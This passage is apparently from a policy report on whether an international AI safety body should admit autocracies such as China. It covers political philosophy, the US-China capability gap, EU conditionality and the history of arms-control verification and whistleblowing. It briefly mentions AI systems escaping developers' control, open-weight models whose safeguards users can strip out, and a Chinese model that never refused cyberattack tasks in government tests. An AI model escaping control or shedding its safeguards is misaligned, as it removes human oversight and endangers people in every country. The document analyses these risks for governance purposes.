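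The Bletchley summit offers some support for political criteria. On the second day, ten countries and the EU backed a plan for governments to help test new models before release. The plan went further than the declaration China had signed, and China was not in the group. But the plan was voluntary, and the group was not entirely democratic, since it included Singapore. Its members shared a willingness to test models and good relations with Washington.

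### From the premises to a rule about entry

Even if all four premises held, supporters would still have to show that the gains from keeping autocracies out outweigh the risk of leaving China, with its frontier developers, outside the rules. They would also have to show that a condition on entry works better than one on votes, equipment or information.

On the evidence so far, these premises support something narrower than requiring members to be democracies. Concern about repression is a reason to be careful with chips and surveillance tools. Concern about reliability is a reason to examine a state's courts and the risk that it will cheat in secret, and getting strict rules depends on finding states that want them. Whether a state holds elections is at best a rough guide to these qualities.

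### The moral argument

Some people would keep repressive governments out even if admitting them did no practical harm. They think a vote on rules for everyone is an honour as well as a tool, and that a government that represses its citizens has no right to speak for them.

John Rawls addressed part of this question in *The Law of Peoples* (1999), where he asked which societies a liberal one should accept as equals. He included some that aren't democracies. What he calls a "decent" people may have no competitive elections, but it must not be aggressive and must respect basic rights, such as the right to life, freedom from slavery and some liberty of conscience. Its officials must also consult the different groups in society and respond seriously to dissent. Rawls thought liberal peoples should treat such a society as a member in good standing, because refusing would be disrespectful and might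 discourage it from reforming itself.

Rawls contrasts decent peoples with "outlaw states", which refuse to comply with reasonable international rules. Liberal and decent peoples need not tolerate outlaw states and may pressure them to change. A Rawlsian AI body would therefore judge states by whether they refrain from aggression and respect basic rights. Requiring elections would be a mistake, because it would exclude decent peoples that don't hold them.

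China would have trouble passing even the less demanding test. The mass detention of Uyghurs in Xinjiang is hard to reconcile with liberty of conscience, and the ruling party punishes a lot of dissent that Rawls would expect it to answer. But Rawls was describing a society of equals, and the parties to an agreement on dangerous technology needn't form one. Liberal states could sign a safety treaty with an outlaw state to avoid a disaster without treating it as a member in good standing.

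In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane ask when an international body has the right to make rules. They look for the continuing consent of democratic states rather than counting every government that consents, because a dictator's signature doesn't express the will of the people he rules. The institution must also avoid serious human rights violations, do better than feasible alternatives, keep to its own stated purposes and procedures, and give outsiders enough information to challenge it.

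By this standard, the 38 signatures on WAICO's agreement count for less than they seem to, since many come from governments that didn't win a free election. But the standard doesn't require an institution to expel autocracies. A universal body could meet it as long as democracies kept consenting, and an exclusive club could fail it if a wider body would control the risks better. The Toda Peace Institute argues that Amodei's plan for a coalition treats developing countries as recipients of benefits and gives them no part in writing the rules, which weakens any authority the coalition claims from democracy.

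In *Two Liberalisms* (2001), the international lawyer Gerry Simpson describes the underlying choice as one between two liberal traditions. "Charter liberalism", named after the UN Charter, treats states as equals and tolerates different political systems, much as a liberal society tolerates citizens with different beliefs. "Liberal anti-pluralism" gives liberal states a higher standing because it values individual freedom above the equality of governments. Both traditions are liberal, so a supporter of regime neutrality isn't necessarily indifferent to human rights.

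Simpson is wary of ranking states because governments have done it before. In the nineteenth century, European powers used a "standard of civilisation" to deny non-European countries, including China, full membership of the international legal order. Foreigners accused of crimes in China could often insist on trial by their own consuls, a privilege Britain and the United States gave up only in 1943. A Chinese diplomat told that his country must reform before joining has good reason to recall this.

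Supporters of political criteria can reject the claim that human rights are a European invention imposed from outside, and can point out that China has accepted some of them by treaty. It has ratified the UN conventions against torture and racial discrimination. In 1998 it signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which guarantees genuine elections, but it has never ratified it. A test based only on China's existing binding obligations would therefore cover what happens in Xinjiang's detention centres, but not one-party rule.

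## The case for technical conditions alone

Supporters of technical conditions can accept all the criticism of China's detention centres and still want China in an international AI body, because they think such a body exists to prevent disasters. They reason in five steps:

1. The gravest risks from AI cross borders.
2. Some of the states able to create those risks are not democracies.
3. A political criterion would keep these states out and would not change them.
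4. A body without them can neither check nor bind them.
5. Entry should therefore rest on technical conditions alone.

### Risks that cross borders

Jordan Ryan, a former UN official, argues along these lines in the Toda Peace Institute's June 2026 reply to Amodei's coalition proposal. A biological weapon designed with the help of a frontier model, or an AI system that escaped its developers' control, would threaten people whichever side their government was on. Ryan thinks developing countries are among the most exposed, because their hospitals have little spare capacity and their infrastructure is poorly defended against hackers.

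Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so the risks it creates can cross borders. *Open-weight models*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a test of GLM-5.3, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. The model used security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but had not yet reached users, to build working attacks for about $1,000 each. Anyone with the weights could try the same attacks against users in any country.

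Supporters of political criteria can object to the word "gravest". If AI makes dictatorship permanent, most of the victims will live under the dictator. Someone who fears permanent dictatorship more than accidents or bioweapons will reject the argument's first premise, and evidence about cyberattacks can't settle which harm is worse.

### How far China is behind

China is the main non-democracy whose companies come anywhere near the frontier, so the second step depends mostly on how good Chinese models are. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and finds that by this measure American companies have developed every leading model since 2023.

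The strongest Chinese models are mostly open-weight, so the gap between open and closed models is a guide to China's position. The guide is rough because Alibaba keeps some of its models closed and American companies release some open ones. In April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 on the index. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The 7.8-point difference is close to the average gap of 8 points that Epoch AI measured between the best open and closed models.

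Two government institutes, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also run their own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested models on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated attacks on computer networks. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, did about as well on the short tasks as American models four months older. In the simulated attacks, it matched only an American model nearly seven months older. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers mathematics, science and programming as well.

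In late November, the Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the gap could widen because the United States had tightened its chip rules and American companies had made it harder to train new models on their models' outputs, a practice called distillation.

| Comparison | Source | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and US models since 2023 | Epoch AI | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
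| Best open and closed models, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall, May 2026 | CAISI | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2, overall, July 2026 | CAISI | About 6 |
| GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking, July 2026 | AISI | 4 to 7 |
| GLM-5.3, hacking, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 |
| Chinese models, press estimate, November 2026 | Tom's Hardware | Up to 9 |

Other measures make the gap look almost closed. Stanford's AI Index found that the best American model led by only 2.7 per cent in March 2026, according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026). In October, Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported a similar figure from Bloomberg Intelligence, based on scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on the LiveBench test.

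Small percentages and long delays are compatible. CAISI assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

and reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by about ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on any task were roughly 14 times as good. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves 97 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 can gain less than three percentage points. A test made up mostly of easy tasks will therefore show almost no gap.

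The measured gap also depends on the test. DeepSeek's published results put V4 Pro about two months behind, while CAISI's tests, some of which are secret, put it eight months behind. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise finds that public tests understate the gap by almost half. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which also enforces the chip controls, but its British counterpart's results are similar. Four to nine months seems a fair range for the gap in late 2026.

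A single release can still change how people see the AI race. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described the launch as resetting the race overnight. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reported that the model completed an average of 17 steps in a simulated 32-step network attack, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 did complete the whole attack in one of ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders.

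### If the gap is large, or grows

A model is dangerous because of what it can do, regardless of how it ranks against other models. Bauschard (2026) makes a similar point in *The Race to What?* when he asks which capability a country is supposed to lead in and for how long. Suppose American models gain some dangerous ability in January. If China is four months behind, its models gain it in May, and if China is nine months behind, they gain it in October. The wider gap gives defenders five more months to prepare. Even if Chinese developers worked at half the American speed, an ability two years away for the Americans would be four years away for them. The second step would be false only if something stopped Chinese progress before Chinese models gained the dangerous ability.

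A wide American lead does weaken the case for admitting China straight away, because the first dangerous models would be American and a group of democracies could regulate them without China's agreement. But Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. If each of three successive models had to wait 90 days, the delays could use up as much as nine months of that lead.

Nobody seems to know how large a lead would be enough. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that people in Washington were asked how far ahead the United States should be, and none had a clear answer. Excluding China until the lead is comfortable could therefore mean excluding it indefinitely.

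### When the offer of membership changes a government

The claim that exclusion wouldn't change anyone can be tested, and the best evidence comes from the EU's dealings with candidate countries. *Costs, Commitment and Compliance* (Schimmelfennig, Engert and Knobel, 2003) compares three hard cases: Latvia, Turkey, and Slovakia under Prime Minister Vladimír Mečiar. The EU offered membership as a reward and withheld it from governments that didn't comply. Whether the offer worked depended on how much compliance would hurt the government politically at home.

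Mečiar had weakened the opposition and the independent institutions that limited him, so complying with the EU's conditions threatened his hold on office. In 1997 the EU left Slovakia out of the first group of countries invited to negotiate, and he did not change course. Voters removed him the next year, and Slovakia joined in 2004. The EU wanted Latvia to make it easier for Russian speakers to become citizens. Many Latvians disliked the idea, but a government could accept it and stay in office, and Latvia relaxed its law in 1998.

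*Europäisierung in Osteuropa* (Schimmelfennig, Engert and Knobel, 2003), which covers Estonia, Latvia, Slovakia and Yugoslavia, finds that the fit between liberal norms and a country's own values mainly affected how its government argued, while the government's actions depended on how much power it stood to lose. *The European Union and democratization in Central and Southeastern Europe since 1989* similarly concludes that the EU has less influence the more a government relies on undemocratic means to stay in office.

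The argument can be written as an inequality. A government has reason to comply when

(p − q) × B > C

where p is its chance of admission if it complies, q its chance if it doesn't, B the value of membership, and C the cost to its hold on power. If members would admit a friendly state anyway, p and q are nearly equal and the condition achieves nothing.

People who think a valuable club can attract outsiders have evidence from the EU's eastern enlargement. Looking back on a large study of it, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier report that candidates changed little and selectively before the EU offered them membership. After the offer, the EU's conditions became the main reason candidates changed, provided that both the promise of entry and the threat of exclusion were credible.

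China also changed a great deal to join the World Trade Organization, but none of those changes required the Communist Party to risk losing power. China negotiated for fifteen years and, according to a 2018 government white paper, revised more than 2,300 national laws and regulations.

A coalition that offered advanced chips could make B large for China, since Qian identifies chips and memory as the main limit on its computing power. However, the leaders of a one-party state may lose everything they have if they hold competitive elections, and they can turn to WAICO instead. A seat in an AI body is very unlikely to persuade them to hold such elections.

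This reasoning doesn't apply to every state or political criterion. A ruler might be much more willing to give up one surveillance practice than to hold a free election, so a conduct test has a better chance of changing behaviour than a regime test. A poorer government might also value training and equipment more than China would.

Turkey shows that domestic politics can also drive reform. According to Saatcioglu, the AKP, which took office in 2002, passed democratic reforms although it was not a liberal party and had no credible promise of EU membership. One motive was to please voters who wanted to join the EU and religious supporters who hoped for more freedom of worship. In Slovakia, too, change came through an election. China's leaders face no such pressure from voters, which is a further reason to doubt that exclusion would lead them to reform.

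### Checking and binding from outside

A government can learn a good deal about AI in a state that hasn't joined any international body. CAISI tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2 without needing China's permission, by downloading its weights and running them on its own servers. It found that the model answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did, and that it never refused to help in ten tasks that involved developing cyberattacks.

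The testers did have to wait for Z.ai to release the model. But UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. They reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks, but neither institute could order Moonshot to delay. AISI points out that developers can't withdraw weights once people have copied them, and that users can strip out the safeguards. If China had joined a body that required testing before release, other members could at least have complained that China had broken a rule.

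Intelligence gathering has a similar limit. In 2021, American researchers used commercial satellite photographs to find about 120 missile silos under construction in a Chinese desert, but a photograph of a data centre can't show whether the owner has tested the model being trained inside.

Chip controls put more direct pressure on developers. After the US Commerce Department put restrictions on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent computing power to Chinese companies, Z.ai reportedly postponed releases, according to Tom's Hardware. The same article lists Huawei's next AI chip at 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, against 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's. But Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence, quoted by Mint, thinks Chinese developers are getting better at working with domestic hardware and that this could weaken the restrictions. Even where the controls work, they slow a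 company down without making it test anything. A company short of chips might also be tempted to use fewer of them for safety tests.

Pressure of this kind can provoke the country it is meant to restrain. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI work if they believed American companies were close to a decisive lead.

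The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, offers a more encouraging precedent from trade. It required members to stop trading in those chemicals with non-members, though a non-member that could show it was keeping to the limits could be exempt. China joined in 1991, after the members had also set up a fund to help developing countries pay the costs. So other states can bind a state that hasn't joined, or push it to join, but in this case the state could end the pressure by accepting technical limits. If the condition had been free elections, China would probably have stayed out and gone on making the chemicals.

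The fourth step is therefore too strong as written. Outsiders can test released models, watch construction sites and slow a rival's progress. They lack access to models before release and an agreed rule to enforce, but they could get both either by joining the body or through a separate treaty with China.

### Ryan's reply to the coalition

Ryan argues that a coalition of democracies would struggle both to verify compliance and to gain legitimacy. Inspectors need access to the places where the risks are, and these may be in countries the coalition distrusts. States are also more likely to follow rules they helped to write. He points to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA's inspections, which governments designed for rivals as well as friends.

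Ryan admits that verification in biology and cybersecurity "has always been difficult". Negotiators spent a decade on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, and the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. He therefore wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verifying AI agreements before the next big advance in AI, with arms control experts designing methods that can work between rivals. The states most exposed to attack would have a central part in setting standards for testing and reporting. A body with wider legitimacy than any one coalition would then certify the most dangerous systems and, where necessary, restrict them.

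The 2001 example partly supports Ryan's case, because a democracy ended the talks, so autocracies aren't alone in resisting inspection. But it also shows that governments may reject the result of ten years of preparation. Ryan's proposal for a body that could restrict a company's best model would require far more of Washington and Beijing than the 2001 draft did.

The nuclear precedent is also less reassuring than he suggests. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 with no political criterion, yet China and France stayed out until 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined. All five had nuclear weapons or later acquired them. Technical conditions remove one reason for staying out, but a state may have others. The treaty still restrained most of its members before 1992, so a body can be useful even when important states have not joined.

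Wide membership can also slow a body's work. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, drew on a workshop about how governments could reach a shared view of AI's dangers. They warned that a report's findings might not lead to global action without the support of countries such as China and France. But they noted that the UN's climate panel, where 195 governments approve each summary line by line, takes five to seven years to produce a report. A developer nine months behind could close that gap several times over in that time. They recommended both a broad process under the UN and a faster annual report led by independent scientists.

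The five steps are compatible with dividing an AI body's work in the same way. They give good reasons not to require elections for membership, but they don't rule out a conduct test that China could accept. To defend using technical conditions alone, supporters need to add that each extra demand gives a government another excuse to stay away, and that preventing disasters is too important to risk that.

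### Lending a name to repression

A body that never mentions human rights may still help governments violate them. Interpol, through which police forces share information, admits states of every regime type, and its constitution forbids any political activity. China nevertheless used it to circulate a wanted notice for Dolkun Isa, a Uyghur activist living in Germany. India cancelled his visa in 2016 because of the notice, and Interpol did not delete the notice until 2018. Meng Hongwei, a vice-minister in China's police ministry, was Interpol's president for much of that time.

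An AI safety body could be misused in similar ways. A company that sold face recognition to the police in Xinjiang might advertise that international inspectors had found its models safe. Chinese officials could hold senior posts in the body and cite those posts at home as proof that the world respected their government.

Supporters of technical conditions reply that the treaty could state that membership implies no judgement of a government's record, and that the body could refuse to certify surveillance products or share tools that would help build them. Members could still punish abuses through other channels. The United States, for example, sanctioned senior Chinese officials over Xinjiang in July 2020, while both countries belonged to the IAEA. Supporters also argue that people living under a repressive government need protection from AI disasters too, and that shutting their government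 out of a safety body doesn't make them any freer.

These answers deal better with certificates and equipment than with the pressure on the body itself to keep quiet. In June 2020 the Associated Press reported that World Health Organization officials had praised China in public early in the Covid-19 outbreak while complaining in private that it was withholding information. They apparently hoped that praise would keep the information coming. The head of an AI inspectorate would face the same temptation whenever access to a Chinese data centre depended on Beijing's goodwill. A rule that inspectors publish their results on a fixed date would help, because nobody would then have to decide when to release findings that might embarrass China.

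## Whether verification needs an open society

Inspectors who publish on a fixed date can still report only what they see, and a supporter of political criteria could argue that they would see too little in a closed state. A developer might train a forbidden model in a data centre that looks like any other, so that only the staff would know. On this argument, staff will talk only where newspapers can print what they say and the law protects them from dismissal or prison. The supporter would conclude that a clean inspection report from a state without these protections proves very little, so a treaty that depends on verification should admit only open societies.

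Requiring an open society on the grounds that the treaty can't work without informants would turn a political criterion into something close to a technical condition. One-party states still couldn't meet it, but the drafters wouldn't have to claim that democracy is better than autocracy.

### Rotblat's citizen reporters

The physicist Joseph Rotblat considered the role of informants in *Societal Verification* (1993), which asked how anyone could police a world without nuclear weapons. He wrote that checks that are 90 to 95 per cent effective are generally good enough for other weapons. In a world without nuclear weapons, however, a state that hid a few warheads could blackmail everyone else, so the checks would have to be almost perfect, and he doubted that technology alone could achieve that.

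Rotblat used "societal verification" to mean monitoring a treaty through the whole community, or large parts of it, in addition to technical experts. Its main form is citizen's reporting, in which people who learn of a violation in their own country tell an international authority. He wanted the treaty to make this a right and a duty, and to require every party to write it into national law. Telling a foreign inspector about a secret weapons plant would then no longer be treason. He also wanted scientists to keep registers of their colleagues and notice who had changed jobs or stopped publishing.

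The idea that citizens could report violations dates from the 1950s. Rotblat quotes a clause by the lawyers Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn that forbids any nation to penalise an informant and provides for rewards and asylum. He also cites a 1958 poll in which 84 per cent of scientists and engineers said they would report violations, compared with 69 per cent of other people. All six countries polled were democracies, and saying you would report a violation is much easier than doing it.

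Rotblat knew that most people expected citizen's reporting to fail under a dictatorship, and he used Saddam Hussein's Iraq as his test case. If nearly every other state had signed the treaty, Iraq could refuse, and the others would take this as a sign that it wanted the bomb. Or it could join and accept monitoring offices on its territory, where a few genuine reports would be enough to start an investigation. The treaty itself would give informants a way to report, so a state wouldn't need a free press before it joined. But Rotblat assumed a climate of trust and a powerful United Nations, and he didn't explain what would protect an Iraqi who was seen entering a monitoring office.

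Later writers gave the term a more technological meaning. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Redefining Societal Verification* looks to social media analysis and commercial satellite images, and Bansak (2012) discusses phone-based sensors that would let citizens help detect violations. Satellites can photograph a closed state as easily as an open one, but a government that censors social media can remove the posts analysts hope to find.

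### Who exposed the secret programmes

Past weapons programmes offer a way to test whether informants need a free press at home.

| Secret | Free press at home? | Who exposed it | Time hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bioweapons programme | No | A scientist who defected in 1989 | About 16 years |
| Cause of the 1979 Sverdlovsk outbreak | No | Émigré press within a year; President Yeltsin confirmed it in 1992 | 13 years until confirmed |
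| Iraqi uranium enrichment | No | A defector and inspectors, 1991 | About 9 years |
| Iraqi bioweapons | No | Inspectors and a defector, 1995 | About 10 years |
| Iran's Natanz enrichment site | No | An exile group, 2002 | About 2 years |
| Taiwan's nuclear weapons work | Only from 1988 | A CIA informant who left in 1988 | About 20 years, though Washington knew of parts earlier |
| South Korean enrichment experiments | Yes | The government, 2004 | 4 years |
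| Israel's plutonium plant | Yes, with military censorship | A technician, through a British newspaper, 1986 | About 20 years |

Insiders helped expose at least five of these secrets, which supports the claim that insiders matter. In all five cases, they took their information to foreigners. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Soviet bioweapons institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. An Iraqi defector told the Americans about the machines Iraq was using to enrich uranium. Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, had been informing the CIA for years before he left with his family in January 1988, the same month Taiwan lifted its restrictions on new newspapers. The United States then made Taiwan close the reactor that could have supplied its plutonium. Insiders can therefore reveal secrets without a free press at home, though they may have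 to leave the country first.

Even in a democracy, the law may not protect whistleblowers. Mordechai Vanunu, who had worked at Israel's Dimona reactor, gave his photographs to the Sunday Times in London. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome before the newspaper published them in October 1986, and he spent 18 years in prison. Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had not violated it, but it had concealed the plutonium plant from the American scientists who visited Dimona in the 1960s.

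South Korea broke its obligations to the IAEA in early 2000, when government scientists used lasers to enrich about 0.2 grams of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent, without telling the agency. The country had competitive elections and a lively press, yet no journalist or whistleblower revealed the experiments. The government disclosed them in August 2004, while preparing the fuller declaration that a new inspection agreement required. The quantity was far too small for a bomb, which may be why the IAEA's Board criticised South Korea without formally finding it in breach.

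The free press did better in the United States. In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that the Pentagon had built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment. Officials called the work defensive and lawful, but they had not declared it to the other parties to the Biological Weapons Convention. The projects were only a few years old, so in this case journalists exposed the work much sooner than defectors had exposed the Soviet program.

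Journalists were also the first to report the Sverdlovsk outbreak. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city and killed at least 66 people. A magazine run by Soviet émigrés in West Germany reported an epidemic within a year, and the US government soon asked Moscow for an explanation. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which several Western scientists found plausible. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who had been the local party chief during the outbreak, admitted the military's role. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped where the victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Outsiders had learned of the outbreak quickly, but they couldn't prove its cause while the Soviet government controlled the evidence.

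Inspectors and defectors reinforced each other in Iraq. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's main nuclear centre while undeclared work went on in nearby buildings. After the war, inspectors followed up a defector's information and photographed trucks carrying enrichment machines away. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) says that the world discovered most of Iraq's bioweapons programme only when Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected after a family dispute. This slightly understates the inspectors' role, because they had already traced large imports of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, and Iraq admitted on 1 July 1995 that it had produced biological agents. Kamel fled five weeks later, and Iraq then admitted that it had put the agents into weapons.

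Insiders can also lie. An Iraqi engineer code-named "Curveball" told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile germ factories, and the United States used his story to justify the 2003 invasion. He later admitted that he had made it up.

The origin of the Natanz disclosure is less clear. In Washington in August 2002, an Iranian exile group announced the site's existence, and some analysts suspect that a foreign intelligence service supplied the information. Inspectors visited six months later.

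These cases can't show how often secret programmes succeed, because nobody can list the ones that remain secret. Open societies may also have fewer secret programmes, if officials expect a leak and decide against cheating. Still, the history contradicts the claim that only open societies can be verified. A weaker version of the claim holds, because a defector who arrives after 16 years is too late to help an AI treaty if a forbidden model takes only months to train.

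### What outsiders can check about AI

Several methods don't depend on anyone inside deciding to speak.

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | How many chips a declared site holds | Chips made or bought in secret |
| Satellite images | Large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines | Underground sites, and what any site is computing |
| Power meters | Roughly how much computing took place | What the computing was for |
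| Inspections | Whether a site matches its declaration | Sites that nobody suspects |
| Hardware-based records | Which models, data and code the chips used | Chips outside the system |
| Embedded evaluators | How a developer tests and uses its models | Projects that the developer hides from them |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how these might fit together. It considers rules on projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared work is what the developer says it is, and rule out undeclared work in both known and hidden data centres.

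Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. Security features inside the chips could record what the chips run. Devices attached to the network could intercept data passing between chips, and sensors outside the chips could measure power use and other physical signs. Trusted computers would then check whether the results match the declared work, without showing inspectors the developer's models or code. The other three layers rely on people. They are whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and interviews with staff.

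Each layer could in principle verify compliance on its own, but the technical layers aren't ready. A government could probably get round them until engineers solve many problems. Some of the strongest network devices would also require manufacturers to redesign the equipment around the chips. The sensors would have a margin of error too. If meters at a site with 100,000 chips were accurate to within 5 per cent, the operator could conceal the work of 5,000 chips. At the speeds assumed earlier, those chips could pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 calculations in about two months.

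Small hidden clusters are even harder to find. A chip of the Nvidia H100 generation, with its share of servers and cooling, uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so 10,000 of them need about 14 megawatts, which should attract attention. If the owner divided them among twenty buildings, each would need 0.7 megawatts, which an ordinary factory could explain. Satellites would help little. Baker and colleagues think tracking chips from the factory onwards and whistleblower programmes could still work, because somebody has to buy, install and maintain the equipment.

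Verifying the purpose of a training run is a different problem. Power measurements may distinguish training a model from running one, but they are too coarse to identify a specific forbidden kind of training. Records of the data and code would reveal much more, but even complete records might not show whether a government wanted a hacking model for defence or attack. Someone who had attended the planning meetings might know, and no sensor can replace that person. A treaty can avoid some of this difficulty by limiting what a model can do, regardless of what its owner intends.

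### How much weight to give whistleblowers

Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes as a full layer of verification because they are simple and governments could start them soon. Large AI projects also have many potential informants. Published contributor lists name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. But Baker and colleagues consider the programmes' effectiveness unclear, because a government could confine a violation to a small group of loyal people, and AI may reduce the number of engineers a project needs.

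Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more pessimistic about whistleblowing, because a government can keep forbidden work away from anyone who might report it, choose loyal staff and privately threaten their families. For the rest of their analysis, they assume that whistleblowing helps in relatively open areas, such as academic research in open societies, but not with militaries or secret government projects. On that assumption, it wouldn't help with a classified American project either. If the argument for requiring open societies depends on insiders reporting violations, it would also justify excluding democracies that run secret military AI projects.

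Harack and colleagues conclude that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Their plan relies on special verification hardware and a data centre that both sides have checked, where computers could test models confidentially. It doesn't require either country to have a free press. They doubt that satellites and spies could verify compliance without the other state's cooperation, so their conclusion depends on the hardware, which still has to be built and installed.

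They give a simple formula for combining checks. If two checks are independent, the chance of evading both is

p = p₁ × p₂

so a cheat with a 20 per cent chance of evading one and a 5 per cent chance of evading the other has a 1 per cent chance of evading both. The formula also helps to show when openness matters. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a violation would escape whistleblowers 90 per cent of the time in a closed state and 50 per cent of the time in an open one.

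| Chance of evading the hardware checks | Evading both, closed state | Evading both, open state |
|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent (immature hardware) | 54 per cent | 30 per cent |
| 5 per cent (mature hardware) | 4.5 per cent | 2.5 per cent |

Openness lowers the chance of undetected cheating by 24 percentage points when hardware is immature, but by only two when it is mature. The argument for admitting only open societies is strongest now and should weaken if the hardware improves. In practice, hardware and openness wouldn't be fully independent checks, because a government that can tamper with sensors can probably also silence the engineers who help it.

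### Writing protection into a treaty

An AI treaty could require a protected way to report violations without requiring a free press. Baker and colleagues describe a version in which a developer would regularly send its relevant staff to a nearby building secured by the inspectors. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so nobody could identify an informant by a long visit. Staff could read the declarations about their own work and say whether they were true. Agreed limits on the questions would protect trade secrets.

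Other proposals add asylum for whistleblowers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends asylum guarantees and reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance, and estimates that governments could set up such a programme in less than a year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, also provides for asylum, but notes that a further agreement may be needed to make persecution for AI whistleblowing legal grounds for it. The treaty would have the United States and China each run their own verification effort, building on their intelligence agencies.

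*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Its findings suggest that programmes work better when they pay whistleblowers, protect them and let them report anonymously. Rotblat wanted inspectors to ignore anonymous reports to guard against hoaxes, and worried that rewards would encourage false reports. The newer evidence is more useful for designing a programme, but it comes only from known cases. Also, an employee who reports a company's fraud isn't in the same danger as one who reports a secret government project.

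The precedent for offering asylum is discouraging. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to interview Iraqi scientists in private and to take them and their families abroad. Few scientists agreed even to a private interview, and many insisted on having a tape recorder or an official present. Their reluctance came from fear, but some outsiders took it as a sign that Iraq was hiding banned weapons, which it no longer had.

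Governments have usually accepted much less than this. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview a site's staff, but only with representatives of the host state present. A rule requiring private interviews would go further and still be compatible with one-party rule. It would probably catch some careless violations, though the Iraqi interviews suggest it couldn't be the main safeguard against a determined closed state.

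A democracy wouldn't automatically meet the requirement either. The EU AI Act extends existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act, but those protections don't entitle a military engineer to give state secrets to foreign inspectors. Baker and colleagues also cite reporting that leading AI companies have suppressed whistleblowers, so an American company's staff might need the protected building as well.

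### When inspection reveals too much

Even a government that intends to comply may refuse inspectors because of what else they would see. Coe and Vaynman argue that this is the main reason arms control is rare. Monitoring has to reveal enough to show that a state isn't cheating, but not so much that its rival gains a military advantage.

Their model has one state that might secretly arm and another that monitors it. In slightly simplified notation, the first state has reason to comply when

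δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The left side is what a state risks losing by cheating. S is the value the agreement creates, λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. The right side is the incentive to cheat, where G is the advantage from the new weapons, k is the cost of the attempt and δ discounts future payoffs.

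Suppose that δ is close to 1, S is 10, λ is 0.1, G is 60 and k is 1. The state will comply if τ, the monitors' chance of catching an attempt in each period, is at least about 44 per cent. If satellites, spies and newspapers already provide that chance, no inspectors are necessary. Otherwise the state must admit inspectors. Now suppose that any inspection good enough to raise the chance above 30 per cent would also reveal where the state's air defences are weak, and that its rival would rather exploit this than keep the agreement. Then no level of inspection is acceptable, even though both states would prefer an agreement to an arms race.

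According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq obstructed inspectors after it had given up its weapons because it thought the United States would use what they learned to help overthrow Saddam. Democracies can have a similar fear. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission.

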